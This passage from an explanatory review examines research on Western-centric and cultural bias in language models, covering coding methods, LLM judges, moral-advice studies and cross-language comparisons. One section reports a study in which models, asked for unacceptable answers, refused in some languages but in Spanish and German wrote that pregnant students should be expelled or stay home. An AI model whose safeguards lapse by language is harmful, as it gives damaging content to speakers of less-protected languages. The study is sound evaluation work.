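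The researchers compared the changes with public opinion. In the WVS, 69.5 percent of Americans preferred freedom to security, against 51.2 percent of Australians, which fits the firearms result. Other matches are weaker. For example, the researchers linked an output hostile to feminism to American opinion, though on average only 44.3 percent of American respondents distrusted the women's movement. Some outputs look more like misunderstandings of the text than changes of values. GPT-3 summarised a French excerpt from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*, for example, as a call to rape.

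Johnson and colleagues picked texts that were likely to conflict with American opinion and judged the outputs in group discussion. They didn't report any written rules for deciding when a value had changed, or how often they agreed with one another. Johnson later described the model's American accent as "not merely stylistic, but structural", but a few runs on a dozen texts can only illustrate such a pattern and can't show how common it is.

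### Turning prose into numbers

Researchers who want a more reliable result write a codebook, a list of categories with rules for applying them. They draft it using a sample of answers, and then at least two people code the same answers separately, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers measure how often the coders agree, revise the unclear rules and code the rest.

Suppose a user asks what to do about an 80-year-old father who can't live alone any more. The table shows an invented five-sentence answer, coded for the reason it offers, the source it names and whether it presents a practice as general or as the custom of a particular group.

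| Sentence | Reason | Source | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with your own needs, because you can't help him if you burn out. | Individual | None | None |
| Most families find that a good care home gives everyone more independence. | Individual | None | General |
| The US National Institute on Aging has advice on choosing one. | None | American | None |
| In some cultures, children take their parents in. | Family duty | None | Particular group |
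| A therapist can help with any guilt you feel. | Individual | None | None |

Three of the four reasons concern the individual, so the answer scores 75 percent on that measure, and its only source is American. The clearest sign of Western-centric framing is in the scope column. The answer mentions both options, but it presents care homes as the norm by saying that "most families" choose them and that "some cultures" take a parent in.

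A second coder might put "none" for the reason in the last sentence, since a therapist could equally help someone who keeps their father at home. The score then drops to two out of three, or 67 percent. The coders agree on four of the five reasons, but they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first coder used "individual", "family duty" and "none" for 60, 20 and 20 percent of the sentences, and the second for 40, 20 and 40 percent. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.36. The observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.69. A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. Many researchers would accept a kappa of 0.69, but not one calculated from only five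 sentences.

High agreement shows that the coders read the rules in the same way, but the rules may still be wrong. Two coders who both regard therapy as culturally neutral will agree about the last sentence of the invented answer. The choice of categories also limits what a study can find. *AlignCultura* (2026) codes four faults: stereotyping, treating a diverse culture as uniform, excessive refusal or hedging, and applying norms in the wrong cultural context. The invented answer could have none of these faults, especially if the user lives somewhere its norms are common, such as Ohio.

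The 75 percent also needs a point of comparison. Lee and colleagues take value codes such as independence, duty and personal ambition from real texts, then compare how often each appears in human and model writing. Across 12 models and four cultures, this comparison predicted the models' culturally related behaviour better than existing methods did. Separate totals for each value still don't show which values occur together. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* therefore treats the joint distribution, which does, as the most informative target. With separate totals, a model that always weighs duty against independence could look the same as one that mentions only duty in half its answers and only independence in the other half.

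### Counting names and comparing languages

Counting the countries, people and organisations in an answer requires less interpretation. Researchers decide what counts as a mention, merge variants such as "USA" and "America", and compare the shares with a baseline such as population. But a count doesn't show the role each name plays. If an answer describes soil erosion in Kenya and recommends a Dutch institute's solution, each country gets one mention. Content audits of environmental answers therefore also record who is cited, blamed or recommended.

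Researchers look for a model's default countries by asking questions that name no country and checking which ones appear in the answers. Many answers mention no place, so some studies require the model to pick one. Users rarely ask for that, and the result can depend on the task. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B invent 93,312 people and give each a plausible country. There was one person for each combination of ten attitudes, such as religiosity and national pride. The model chose countries in North America and Europe most often, with the United States first, followed by countries in Asia.

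Comparing answers to the same question in different languages shows whether the framing depends on the language. Researchers translate the question, have a fluent speaker check it, collect several answers in each language and code them all with the same codebook. A difference between languages matters only if it is larger than the difference between repeated answers in one language. Translation can change the question. "Second grader" has no gender in English but needs one in French, and Johnson and colleagues got a very different answer about de Beauvoir when they changed the second grader from male to female. Even a perfect translation doesn't isolate one culture, since a language such as Spanish is spoken in many countries.

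### Language models as judges

Human coders can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most large studies use an LLM judge, as the InsideOut test did. Researchers give another model the codebook and the answers, have it assign the codes, then check a sample of its codes by hand.

The judge's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of its instructions, even for a task as simple as finding place names. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested three sets of instructions on 264 answers in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque. The judge's accuracy was 71, 69 and 95 percent when it had to find both countries and regions within them. When it had to find only countries, its accuracy with the best instructions was 98 percent. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the instructions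 using the same answers on which they measured accuracy.

A judge model can also share the bias it is supposed to detect. If its training leads it to treat independence as common sense, it may not code "start with your own needs" as a value. The risk is greatest when a model judges its own answers, as GPT-4o did for Kabir and colleagues. Two of the researchers checked 200 of its classifications and found 95.7 percent correct. This suggests that GPT-4o can match answers to survey options, but it is little evidence that the model can detect subtler framing. Adding a second judge from another company helps only if the two don't share the bias. People from the culture in question can catch errors that both models make.

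### Why so much Japan?

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues combined several of these techniques. They wrote 1,320 questions on eleven subjects with the help of GPT-5.1, removed references to places, and translated the questions into 23 other languages. A typical question is what values shape family life "in region/place", with an instruction to be brief and choose the place. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered all 31,680 versions. GPT-4o mini, one of the eight, then listed up to five places per answer.

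Most answers stayed close to the language of the question. The researchers counted these "own" countries, where the language is official, separately from the rest:

| Model | Own countries, as a share of questions | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
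| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

In the last two columns, which leave out own countries, Japan led in five models and the United States in two, with a tie in Gemini. The percentages are of all questions, including those where the judge found no place. Command R's 43 percent is low partly because 4,815 of its answers had no identifiable place. Its share of the remaining questions is about 51 percent.

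The totals are 13,261 mentions for Japan and 9,518 for the United States, but the comparison is uneven. The totals exclude mentions of a language's "own" countries, so English questions add 2,893 mentions for Japan and none for the United States. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan's lead is smaller (10,368 to 8,782), and each country is ahead in eleven languages. Most of the remaining gap comes from questions in Chinese and Russian. When all mentions in English are counted, the models still named Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times to 2,028).

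The ranking varied by subject. The United States overtook Japan in geography and the economy, and Japan dropped to third or fourth place only in politics and history. Greece stood out in answers about beliefs, China in politics and France in history. South Korea came third in media and entertainment.

Models also named fewer countries in languages with little text online. They averaged 157 different countries in English but only 41 in Assamese. The language's own countries made up 83 percent of the total in Assamese, compared with 31 percent in English. Across the 24 languages, the number of countries tended to rise with the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training (a rank correlation of 0.84).

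The models mention some parts of the world far more than others, but the overall pattern looks more like a Northern bias than a Western one. Leaving out mentions of a country in its own official languages, the United States, France, Italy, Britain and Germany together have 19,296 mentions, compared with 13,261 for Japan alone. These six countries total 32,557, while India, China, Mexico, Brazil and Egypt total 12,695. India's count is low partly because four of the 24 languages are official there, so mentions of India in those languages are excluded.

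A country that a model names often is also not necessarily the one its answers present as normal. If a question about traditional dances doesn't specify a place, a model might name Japan because English-language writing so often presents it as a striking example of a distinctive culture. Such an answer could still reflect a Western standpoint. The study counted places but did not code how the answers described them, so it can't show whether they reflected one.

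To find out where the preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave the English questions to eight open models before and after post-training. Average mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341, and increased in every model. Average mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343, but increased in only four models and fell in the other four. The average number of questions for which a model gave no usable place also fell, from 243 to 13. Per hundred questions with a usable place, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26. Post-training therefore seems to have added a preference for Japan to an existing preference for the United States.

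The researchers narrowed this down further using OLMo, a family of models whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training. The largest change came during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. In OLMo-3-7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 at this stage and reached 478 in the finished model. In OLMo-2-7B, mentions of the United States increased most, from 97 to 520 and then 566.

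Models without post-training don't reliably follow instructions, so their prompts included worked examples, which the finished models didn't need. To check whether the examples explained the difference, the researchers gave three finished OLMo models the same prompt with examples. Japan and the United States still tended to be mentioned most. Post-training didn't change every model in the same way. In the smallest of the three Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, mentions of China rose from 32 to 310 after post-training, nearly level with Japan's 321.

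## Do chatbots give Western answers to moral questions?

People usually describe an unhappy marriage to a chatbot and ask what to do, rather than ask it to rate divorce on a scale from 1 to 10. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (April 2026), the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on personal problems of this kind. Venkata reports that all three gave more individualist advice than the values of the users' countries would predict. The advice does lean towards individualism, but the published figures for the gap are unreliable because most of the benchmarks come from the wrong survey questions.

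### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Some people in the dilemmas want to drop a degree their parents chose, feel nothing for the partner their family picked, or need therapy that their relatives consider shameful. Others must decide whether to take a job abroad while their parents age, or whether to report a relative who is harming people. Every dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

For nine countries (Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany and Japan), Venkata wrote three versions of each dilemma. One was in the country's language and didn't name the country. Another was in the same language and added a sentence such as "I am from India". The last was in English with that sentence added. The United States got only the plain English version. That makes 28 versions of each dilemma and, with ten dilemmas and three models, 840 answers. (The abstract gives seven languages,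 but the tables list nine.)

Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) through 3 (balanced) to 5 (strongly individualist). They received the answer and the user's country but not the dilemma. Their scores correlated only moderately (0.58), and the two models may also share biases. Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted a benchmark for the country, taken from the World Values Survey (WVS) and converted to the same scale. A positive result means the advice was more individualist than the country's values.

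On average, the advice was more individualist than the benchmark, by a gap of +0.76. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan, the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the benchmark. It was similar for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89), and about half as large for Gemini (+0.46). Venkata concludes that the models push users in collectivist societies towards individualism, and that their advice to Japanese users reflects an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

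### One dilemma, step by step

A woman who has been married for six months writes that her husband and both families expect her to leave her job and run the household, but she does not want to give up her career. In one version she adds that she is from India. Suppose the model tells her that her career matters and suggests ways to talk to her husband, and both judges give the answer a 4. India's benchmark for the dilemma is 1.00, so the gap is +3, which looks like a severe clash with Indian values.

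Venkata describes the benchmark as a measure of attitudes to gender roles, taken from question 75 of the World Values Survey. In the survey's questionnaire, however, question 75 is about how much confidence people have in universities. An answer of 1 means "a great deal", so India's 1.00 most likely reflects trust in universities rather than views on whether a wife should work.

The same happened with most of the other dilemmas. The table shows the five for which Venkata gives exact gaps. The advice scores in the second column come from adding the average benchmark to each gap.

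| Dilemma | Advice score | Reported gap | Benchmark as labelled | What the survey question asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wife's career | 4.3 | +1.85 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage | 4.2 | +1.78 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Unhappy marriage | 3.9 | +1.44 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Religious event or career | 3.2 | −0.04 | Religion | Importance of religion |
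| Challenging a manager | 3.1 | −0.26 | Authority | Confidence in the government |

The benchmark labelled "obedience", used for two further dilemmas, is a question about whether men make better business executives than women. Only the religion benchmark matches its label.

The values fit the wrong questions, so the error is not just a slip in the numbering. On the "divorce" benchmark, Germans and Americans score as slightly more traditional than Indians. On "gender roles", Germans score as more traditional than Nigerians. The same survey had better questions, including whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents and whether children suffer when their mother works for pay.

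The scaling also partly fixes the direction of some countries' gaps before any model answers. Advice can't score below a benchmark of 1 or above a benchmark of 5. Japan has a 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, and Nigeria has a 1.00 or 1.09 on four. Venkata attributes the benchmarks of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which several countries have, to the floor or ceiling of the survey's response scale. But a national average can only reach the floor or ceiling if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. Venkata probably rescaled the averages so that the lowest-scoring country got 1 and the highest-scoring country got 5.

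### What remains without the benchmarks

The judges' scores don't depend on the survey, but the average answer still scored about 3.8, on the individualist side of balanced. Scores also still varied by dilemma. Models favoured personal choice in marriage and were close to neutral about work, where they tended to advise caution with a manager even when the user was sure they had a better plan.

The results for individual countries look different, however. Advice to Japanese users averaged 3.7, about the same as advice to Chinese and Mexican users, so the reversal comes from Japan's unusually high benchmark (4.1) rather than from the advice. Advice to Indian users averaged 3.0, which the judges' scale defines as balanced. Advice to Nigerian users averaged 3.9, but a third of their questions were in plain English with no country named, identical to the American ones, so the models couldn't tell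 that these users were supposed to be Nigerian. Answers to those questions scored 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the United States.

Naming the country changed the advice. Answers to English questions averaged 3.05 when the user added "I am from India" and 4.40 when the user added "I am from Germany", so models don't give everyone the same Western answer. But when an English question named no country, the average was about 4.2, which was more individualist than the English answers for every named country except Germany. This is better evidence of a Western default than the gaps are, because it compares the models' answers with each other rather than with a survey. The judges knew each user's country, which may have influenced their scores. However, answers to English questions that named no country scored almost the same whether the judges saw the user as Nigerian or American, which suggests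 that this effect was small.

The language of the question mattered less. With the country named in both cases, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the user's language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, which could be chance. Venkata used Google Translate for the translations, so some of these small shifts may come from awkward wording.

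### Do models know how moral judgements vary?

A model might give a Nigerian the same advice as a German because it is biased toward individualist values, or because it lacks information about how Nigerians see the matter. Several studies test whether models have this information by asking them to estimate what people in a given country think.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested language models against World Values Survey answers from 55 countries on 19 behaviours, such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. The study compared the probability a model gave a sentence such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" with that of the same sentence ending in "never justifiable", then repeated this with other pairs of words and averaged the results. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always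 justifiable), people's average rating was −0.58, while the models' averages ran from 0.10 to 0.47. The models' ratings also differed less between countries, with an average variance of no more than 0.021 in any model, compared with 0.075 in the survey. In two models, homosexuality was among the topics with the most agreement between countries, although it was one of the most divisive in the survey.

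Those results come from very old or very small models. They were versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-2 dates from 2019. The claim that models rate most behaviour as more acceptable than people do is also weak for these models. A model can assign a higher probability to "always justifiable" simply because the phrase is more common.

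The companion study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), added larger models. Ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had a correlation of about 0.5 with the WVS, while Llama 3.3 70B's had a correlation of only 0.04. But the OpenAI models gave a number directly, whereas the researchers calculated Llama's ratings from probabilities. In a later study by some of the same researchers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.66 with probabilities and 0.75 with direct ratings, so changes in the test can apparently move a model's score from near zero to fairly high.

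That later study, *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), asked 20 models to recall a country's norms and reason about them before giving a rating. The correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Averaged over all models, it was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western regions.

The correlation of 0.90 pools all the topics and countries, so a model could get a high score even if it gave every country the same ratings. People almost everywhere condemn terrorism and wife-beating more than divorce, and a model that reproduced only this shared pattern could still score well.

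*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) avoided this by comparing countries separately for each behaviour. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated the average rating in each society.

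| Model | Size of differences between societies, relative to the survey | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average error in acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | −0.44 |

Much stronger models still flatten differences between societies, estimating them at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Even after correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers, the correlations were only between 0.26 and 0.40. The models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in sexual propriety than about differences in where reading a newspaper is considered rude.

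All four models rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. This doesn't directly refute the other half of the 2025 finding, which concerned subjects such as divorce and abortion, but it is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to find everything permissible.

The high share of students in the survey, about 70 percent of respondents, probably doesn't explain the models' poor performance. In the 54 societies with enough students to check, students' ratings were almost the same as the full sample's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely helped.

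When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the US estimate was the second closest. But the answers weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey responses, and between 3 and 23 other societies, depending on the model, were a better match. The default answers are American in the sense that they resemble the models' estimates for the United States, which isn't quite the same as matching American norms.

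*Mind the Gap* found that popular models generally matched Asian public opinion on broad social issues. They did badly on religion, and worst on the views of religious minorities, where they often amplified negative stereotypes.

### Western and Chinese models

If the Western lean comes from American companies, Chinese models should not share it. In a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report a clear split between Western models, which put autonomy first, and Chinese models, which favour harmony. They attribute this to "cultural imprinting" in both pretraining and post-training. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar difference. An "Eastern-centric" model scored −0.89 on individualism, meaning strongly collectivist, while a "Western-centric" model's individualism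 scores were much closer to those of the United States than to China's.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, reached a different result. It gave two questionnaires to ten American models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and ten Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The questionnaires were the 19 WVS questions on what is justifiable and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers standardised each person's and each model's ratings to show which items they rated higher than others, then compared the resulting patterns.

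All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, models made in China showed less of this lean, but the difference was only about a tenth of the size of the lean. On the other questionnaire, being made in China made no detectable difference. The WVS result came mostly from a few items. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them.

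These findings can both be true, because Kan and colleagues compared models with other models, while Haslett and colleagues compared models with people. A Chinese model could value harmony more than GPT-4.1 does and still be closer to the American public than to the Chinese public. The three Chinese Qwen2.5 models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested are consistent with this. All of them leaned towards self-expression, but to different degrees (from 1.81 to 3.38 on the map's horizontal axis). Haslett and colleagues also review an earlier comparison that found American models individualist and Chinese models collectivist, but it measured all of them against just 30 Chinese university students.

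Most tested models, including Chinese ones, thus seem to lean Western, though probably not to the same degree. Haslett and colleagues compared only two countries, so their finding that models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people leaves open whether the models are closest to Americans, Swedes or Uruguayans. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire also separates the two publics poorly, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents. But every model leaned towards Americans much more strongly than the Chinese average did, so this can't account for all of the lean.

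### Western values, caution or the person asking?

Individualist advice can come from siding with the person in the dilemma rather than from individualist values. Venkata describes the ten dilemmas as symmetrical, with neither option obviously correct, but most of the people in them have already made up their minds. The student hates the degree and wants to leave. The wife does not want to give up her career. The person with severe anxiety writes "I feel I genuinely need help", and a doctor has already recommended therapy. An adviser with no view on individualism would score as individualist just by taking these people's side.

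The national average is also a poor benchmark for these people. A wife who doesn't want to give up her career, for example, has already rejected the view that she should stay at home. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also gives grounds for refusing to push someone into a marriage, since it requires the free consent of both spouses.

Support for the asker can't be the whole explanation, though, because the user's wishes were the same in every version of a dilemma, yet the advice moved by more than a point depending on whether the user claimed to be Indian or German. The country evidently changed how much weight the models gave to family and community. When the user wrote in English and named no country, the weight was the same as for a Western country.

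The other possible explanation is that developers train models to avoid harm. Haslett and colleagues suggest that this may account for part of the American lean. Americans and models both gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others and preventing suffering, while Chinese respondents rated them only average. Removing the care items reduced the lean on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire by about a third, which leaves most of it unexplained. The WVS items are harder to explain this way, because avoiding harm fits with opposing corporal punishment but has little to do with accepting casual sex.

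Caution fits some of the other results better. It could explain why models advise tact towards a manager and rate everyday behaviour as less acceptable than people do. But it can also explain opposite answers to the same question, since a cautious adviser might tell an unhappy wife to leave for her own wellbeing or to stay for her children's sake.

Reversing the dilemmas would help separate these explanations. For example, a woman might want to leave her career to run the household while her husband and friends insist that she keep working. A model that tends to support the asker's wishes would help her leave, while one that tends to rank careers above family duty would encourage her to keep working. None of Venkata's ten dilemmas is clearly of this kind. The closest is the one about an eldest child who has a job offer abroad, can see that the parents are struggling, and never states a preference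 outright.

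## Does the answer change when the question is asked in another language?

When a user asks a moral question in Hindi, a chatbot might draw on what people have written in Hindi and answer more as Hindi speakers would. Or it might express the same values in whatever language the user writes. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) compare the first kind of model to a multitude of monolingual models inside a single one, and the second to a polyglot.

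A polyglot model would give the same answer in every language, apart from the variation that appears when it is asked the same question twice. A model that is a multitude would give answers that differ between languages by more than that variation, and in the same way as the opinions of the people who speak those languages. For example, asking in Hindi would bring the answer closer to Indian opinion than asking in English. Many studies check only whether the answers differ, which can happen for reasons unrelated to culture, such as a model's weaker Hindi.

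Labat and colleagues' own results partly fit each expectation. They gave more than thirty models value-survey questions that human translators had translated into eight European languages. Larger models with post-training were more consistent, and some questions produced total agreement. But all the consistent post-trained models seemed to answer certain other questions differently depending on the language.

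### Different verdicts, similar reasoning

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish whether actions were morally acceptable. The 2026 revision covers 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including some from the Llama, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The researchers translated two sets of English dilemmas and one Chinese set into the other languages. A fourth set, UniMoral, has scenarios and human verdicts that its makers collected separately in each language.

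On UniMoral, models agreed with the human majority most in English and least in Hindi. Their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If asking in a language led models to answer with its speakers' values, the scores should be about the same in every language. Even on the dilemmas written in Chinese, models did slightly better in English than in Chinese, and best in Russian.

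But the Hindi score of 0.32 is too low to be evidence of a moral outlook. With two actions to choose from, random guessing would score about 0.5 and always picking the same action about 0.33. The models may have failed at the task in Hindi, for example by favouring one option or getting the answer format wrong. The best score on the Chinese dilemmas, 0.51, is also close to chance. Because the UniMoral scenarios differ between languages, some sets may be harder than others.

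Farid and colleagues then looked at how one model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its verdicts. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each explanation on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges an action by its consequences for everyone's wellbeing, came first in five languages, with 38 to 56 percent of the total. Deontology, which judges an action by duties and rules, came first in Hindi, with 38 percent.

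Verdicts can differ between languages even when the reasoning is similar, because utilitarianism involves weighing consequences but doesn't set how much each one counts. Suppose a mother pushes to the front of a clinic queue because her child has a fever. A chatbot might answer in English that this is acceptable because the child's need outweighs a few minutes' delay for the others. In Arabic, it might answer that this is wrong because queue-jumping breeds resentment and leaves everyone worse off. A model can also get a verdict wrong and still give a standard-sounding reason for it.

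Part of the similarity may come from the test itself, because some prompts named the framework to use. One Hindi prompt told the model that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics and asked which action was better for overall wellbeing. The researchers used equivalent prompts in all six languages, which would make the reasoning look alike even if the model's values changed. An expert checked 40 of the judge's ratings, and the average error was twice as large in Hindi (0.14) as in English (0.07). The check didn't cover the other four languages.

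Farid and colleagues' description of the utilitarian pattern as Western-oriented is questionable. The theory does come from British philosophers, chiefly Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, but judging actions by their results is much older. The Chinese philosopher Mozi judged policies by their benefit to everyone more than two thousand years before Bentham. One of the studies Farid and colleagues cite for the Western link, by Costa and colleagues (2014), instead found that people make more utilitarian choices when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. Deontology could just as well be called Western, since its best-known theorist is Immanuel Kant. It would be more informative to know what the model counts as a harm, such as whether it includes a family's shame.

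The researchers also tested whether the choices followed the moral values that human annotators reported in each language. They found no significant link with any of these values in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With only 194 dilemmas per language, the test could easily have missed a modest link, but the result doesn't support the "multitude" expectation.

### Refusing in one language and answering in another

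*Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (Yu, Choi and Kim, 2025) introduces MSQAD, a dataset built from Human Rights Watch news articles on 17 topics, such as refugees and children's rights. A GPT model turned the articles into sensitive questions, and the researchers produced versions in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, German and Hindi. They asked for an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to each question and recorded whether the model refused to write the unacceptable one.

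One question is how Mozambique can deal with pregnant students and young mothers leaving school. When prompted for an unacceptable answer, the model refused in English, Korean, Chinese and Hindi. In Spanish it wrote that schools should expel the students, and in German that the students should just stay at home.

To find out whether such differences are more than chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores every question where the two languages had the same outcome. Suppose a model gets 500 questions in Chinese and German. It refuses 150 in both languages and answers 230 in both, so these 380 questions say nothing about which language makes it refuse more. Of the remaining 120, it refuses 90 only in Chinese and 30 only in German. If language made no difference, the split should be close to 60 and 60. The test measures how far the two counts, b and c, are from an even split:

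χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 30)² / 120 = 30

A value above about 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so 30 is strong evidence of a difference. A split of 65 and 55 would give only 0.83. The statistic also grows with the number of questions, and doubling every count would double it to 60, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean a large difference.

Yu and colleagues compared all 15 pairs of languages on nine topics and found a significant difference in 127 of the 135 comparisons. Refusals were most common in Hindi, Chinese and Korean, and least common in German and Spanish. The difference in refusals reflects how well the safeguards work in each language. The model was asked for something unacceptable when it gave the Spanish answer about expelling students, so that answer is not its advice to Spanish speakers.

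For the acceptable answers, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content. They then used a second test, PERMANOVA, to check whether answers in two languages were further apart than answers in the same language. Nearly every pair of languages differed, and English differed most from the others. Yu and colleagues suggest that the English answers were more detailed. When asked about allegations of torture involving refugees in Malaysia, the model proposed concrete steps in English, Chinese and German but was briefer in Hindi. The study counts differences in informativeness as "ethical bias", so a significant result may mean only that answers in one language were more detailed. All the questions also start from the concerns of one New York-based organisation, whatever language they are translated into.

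### The effect of language depends on the model

In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play the parties to an invented maritime crisis based on the disputes between Turkey and Greece. They played ten five-round games in English and ten in Turkish. GPT-4o scored every public statement for coercive rhetoric, from 0 (cooperative) to 1 (ultimatums and threats).

| Model | Role modelled on | English | Turkish |
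|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Greece | 0.645 | 0.765 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.480 | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | An international body | 0.870 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4o | Turkey | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| Mistral Large | France and the EU | 0.834 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Russia | 0.445 | 0.385 |

Only the changes in the first three rows remained significant after a correction for twelve tests. Llama became more threatening in Turkish, while Gemini and DeepSeek became less so. GPT-4o's score barely moved, but ten games per language are too few to rule out a small effect. The results differed across the three American models (Llama, Gemini and GPT-4o), which makes it hard to attribute a single language effect to Western models as a group.

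Each model always played the same role, so the test can't fully separate the effect of using Turkish from the effect of how Turkish texts portray, say, Greece. In Mehmetcik's earlier study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was much more coercive in Turkish. GPT-4o is older than GPT-5.5, so Mehmetcik's suggestion that OpenAI improved its multilingual training between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o has the order backwards. If both results hold, the newer model is less stable across languages.

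*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) also found differences between models when it had eight of them vote yes or no on 48 Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with only tens of thousands of speakers. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the proposals, Claude on 93.8 percent, Llama on 58.3 percent and Mistral on 50 percent. Mistral voted yes on 17 percent of proposals in German and 82 percent in Romansh, though it declined to answer 42 percent of the time in Romansh. If those refusals counted as no votes, the 82 percent would fall to about 48.

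Dilemmas about Chinese values give similarly mixed results. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) describes 86,400 test items in six languages. Each item offers a choice between an action that fits one of twelve Chinese social values and an action that conflicts with it. Choices on the same dilemma differed between languages, and preferences also differed between models.

### Values, manner and quality

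Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, studied the effect of language in real conversations. It sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, covering three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude's website. Claude labelled which of 339 values appeared in each answer. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, the researchers summarised which values tend to occur together in four axes, including warmth against rigour and deference against caution.

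Across languages, Claude's answers differed most in their balance of warmth and rigour. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

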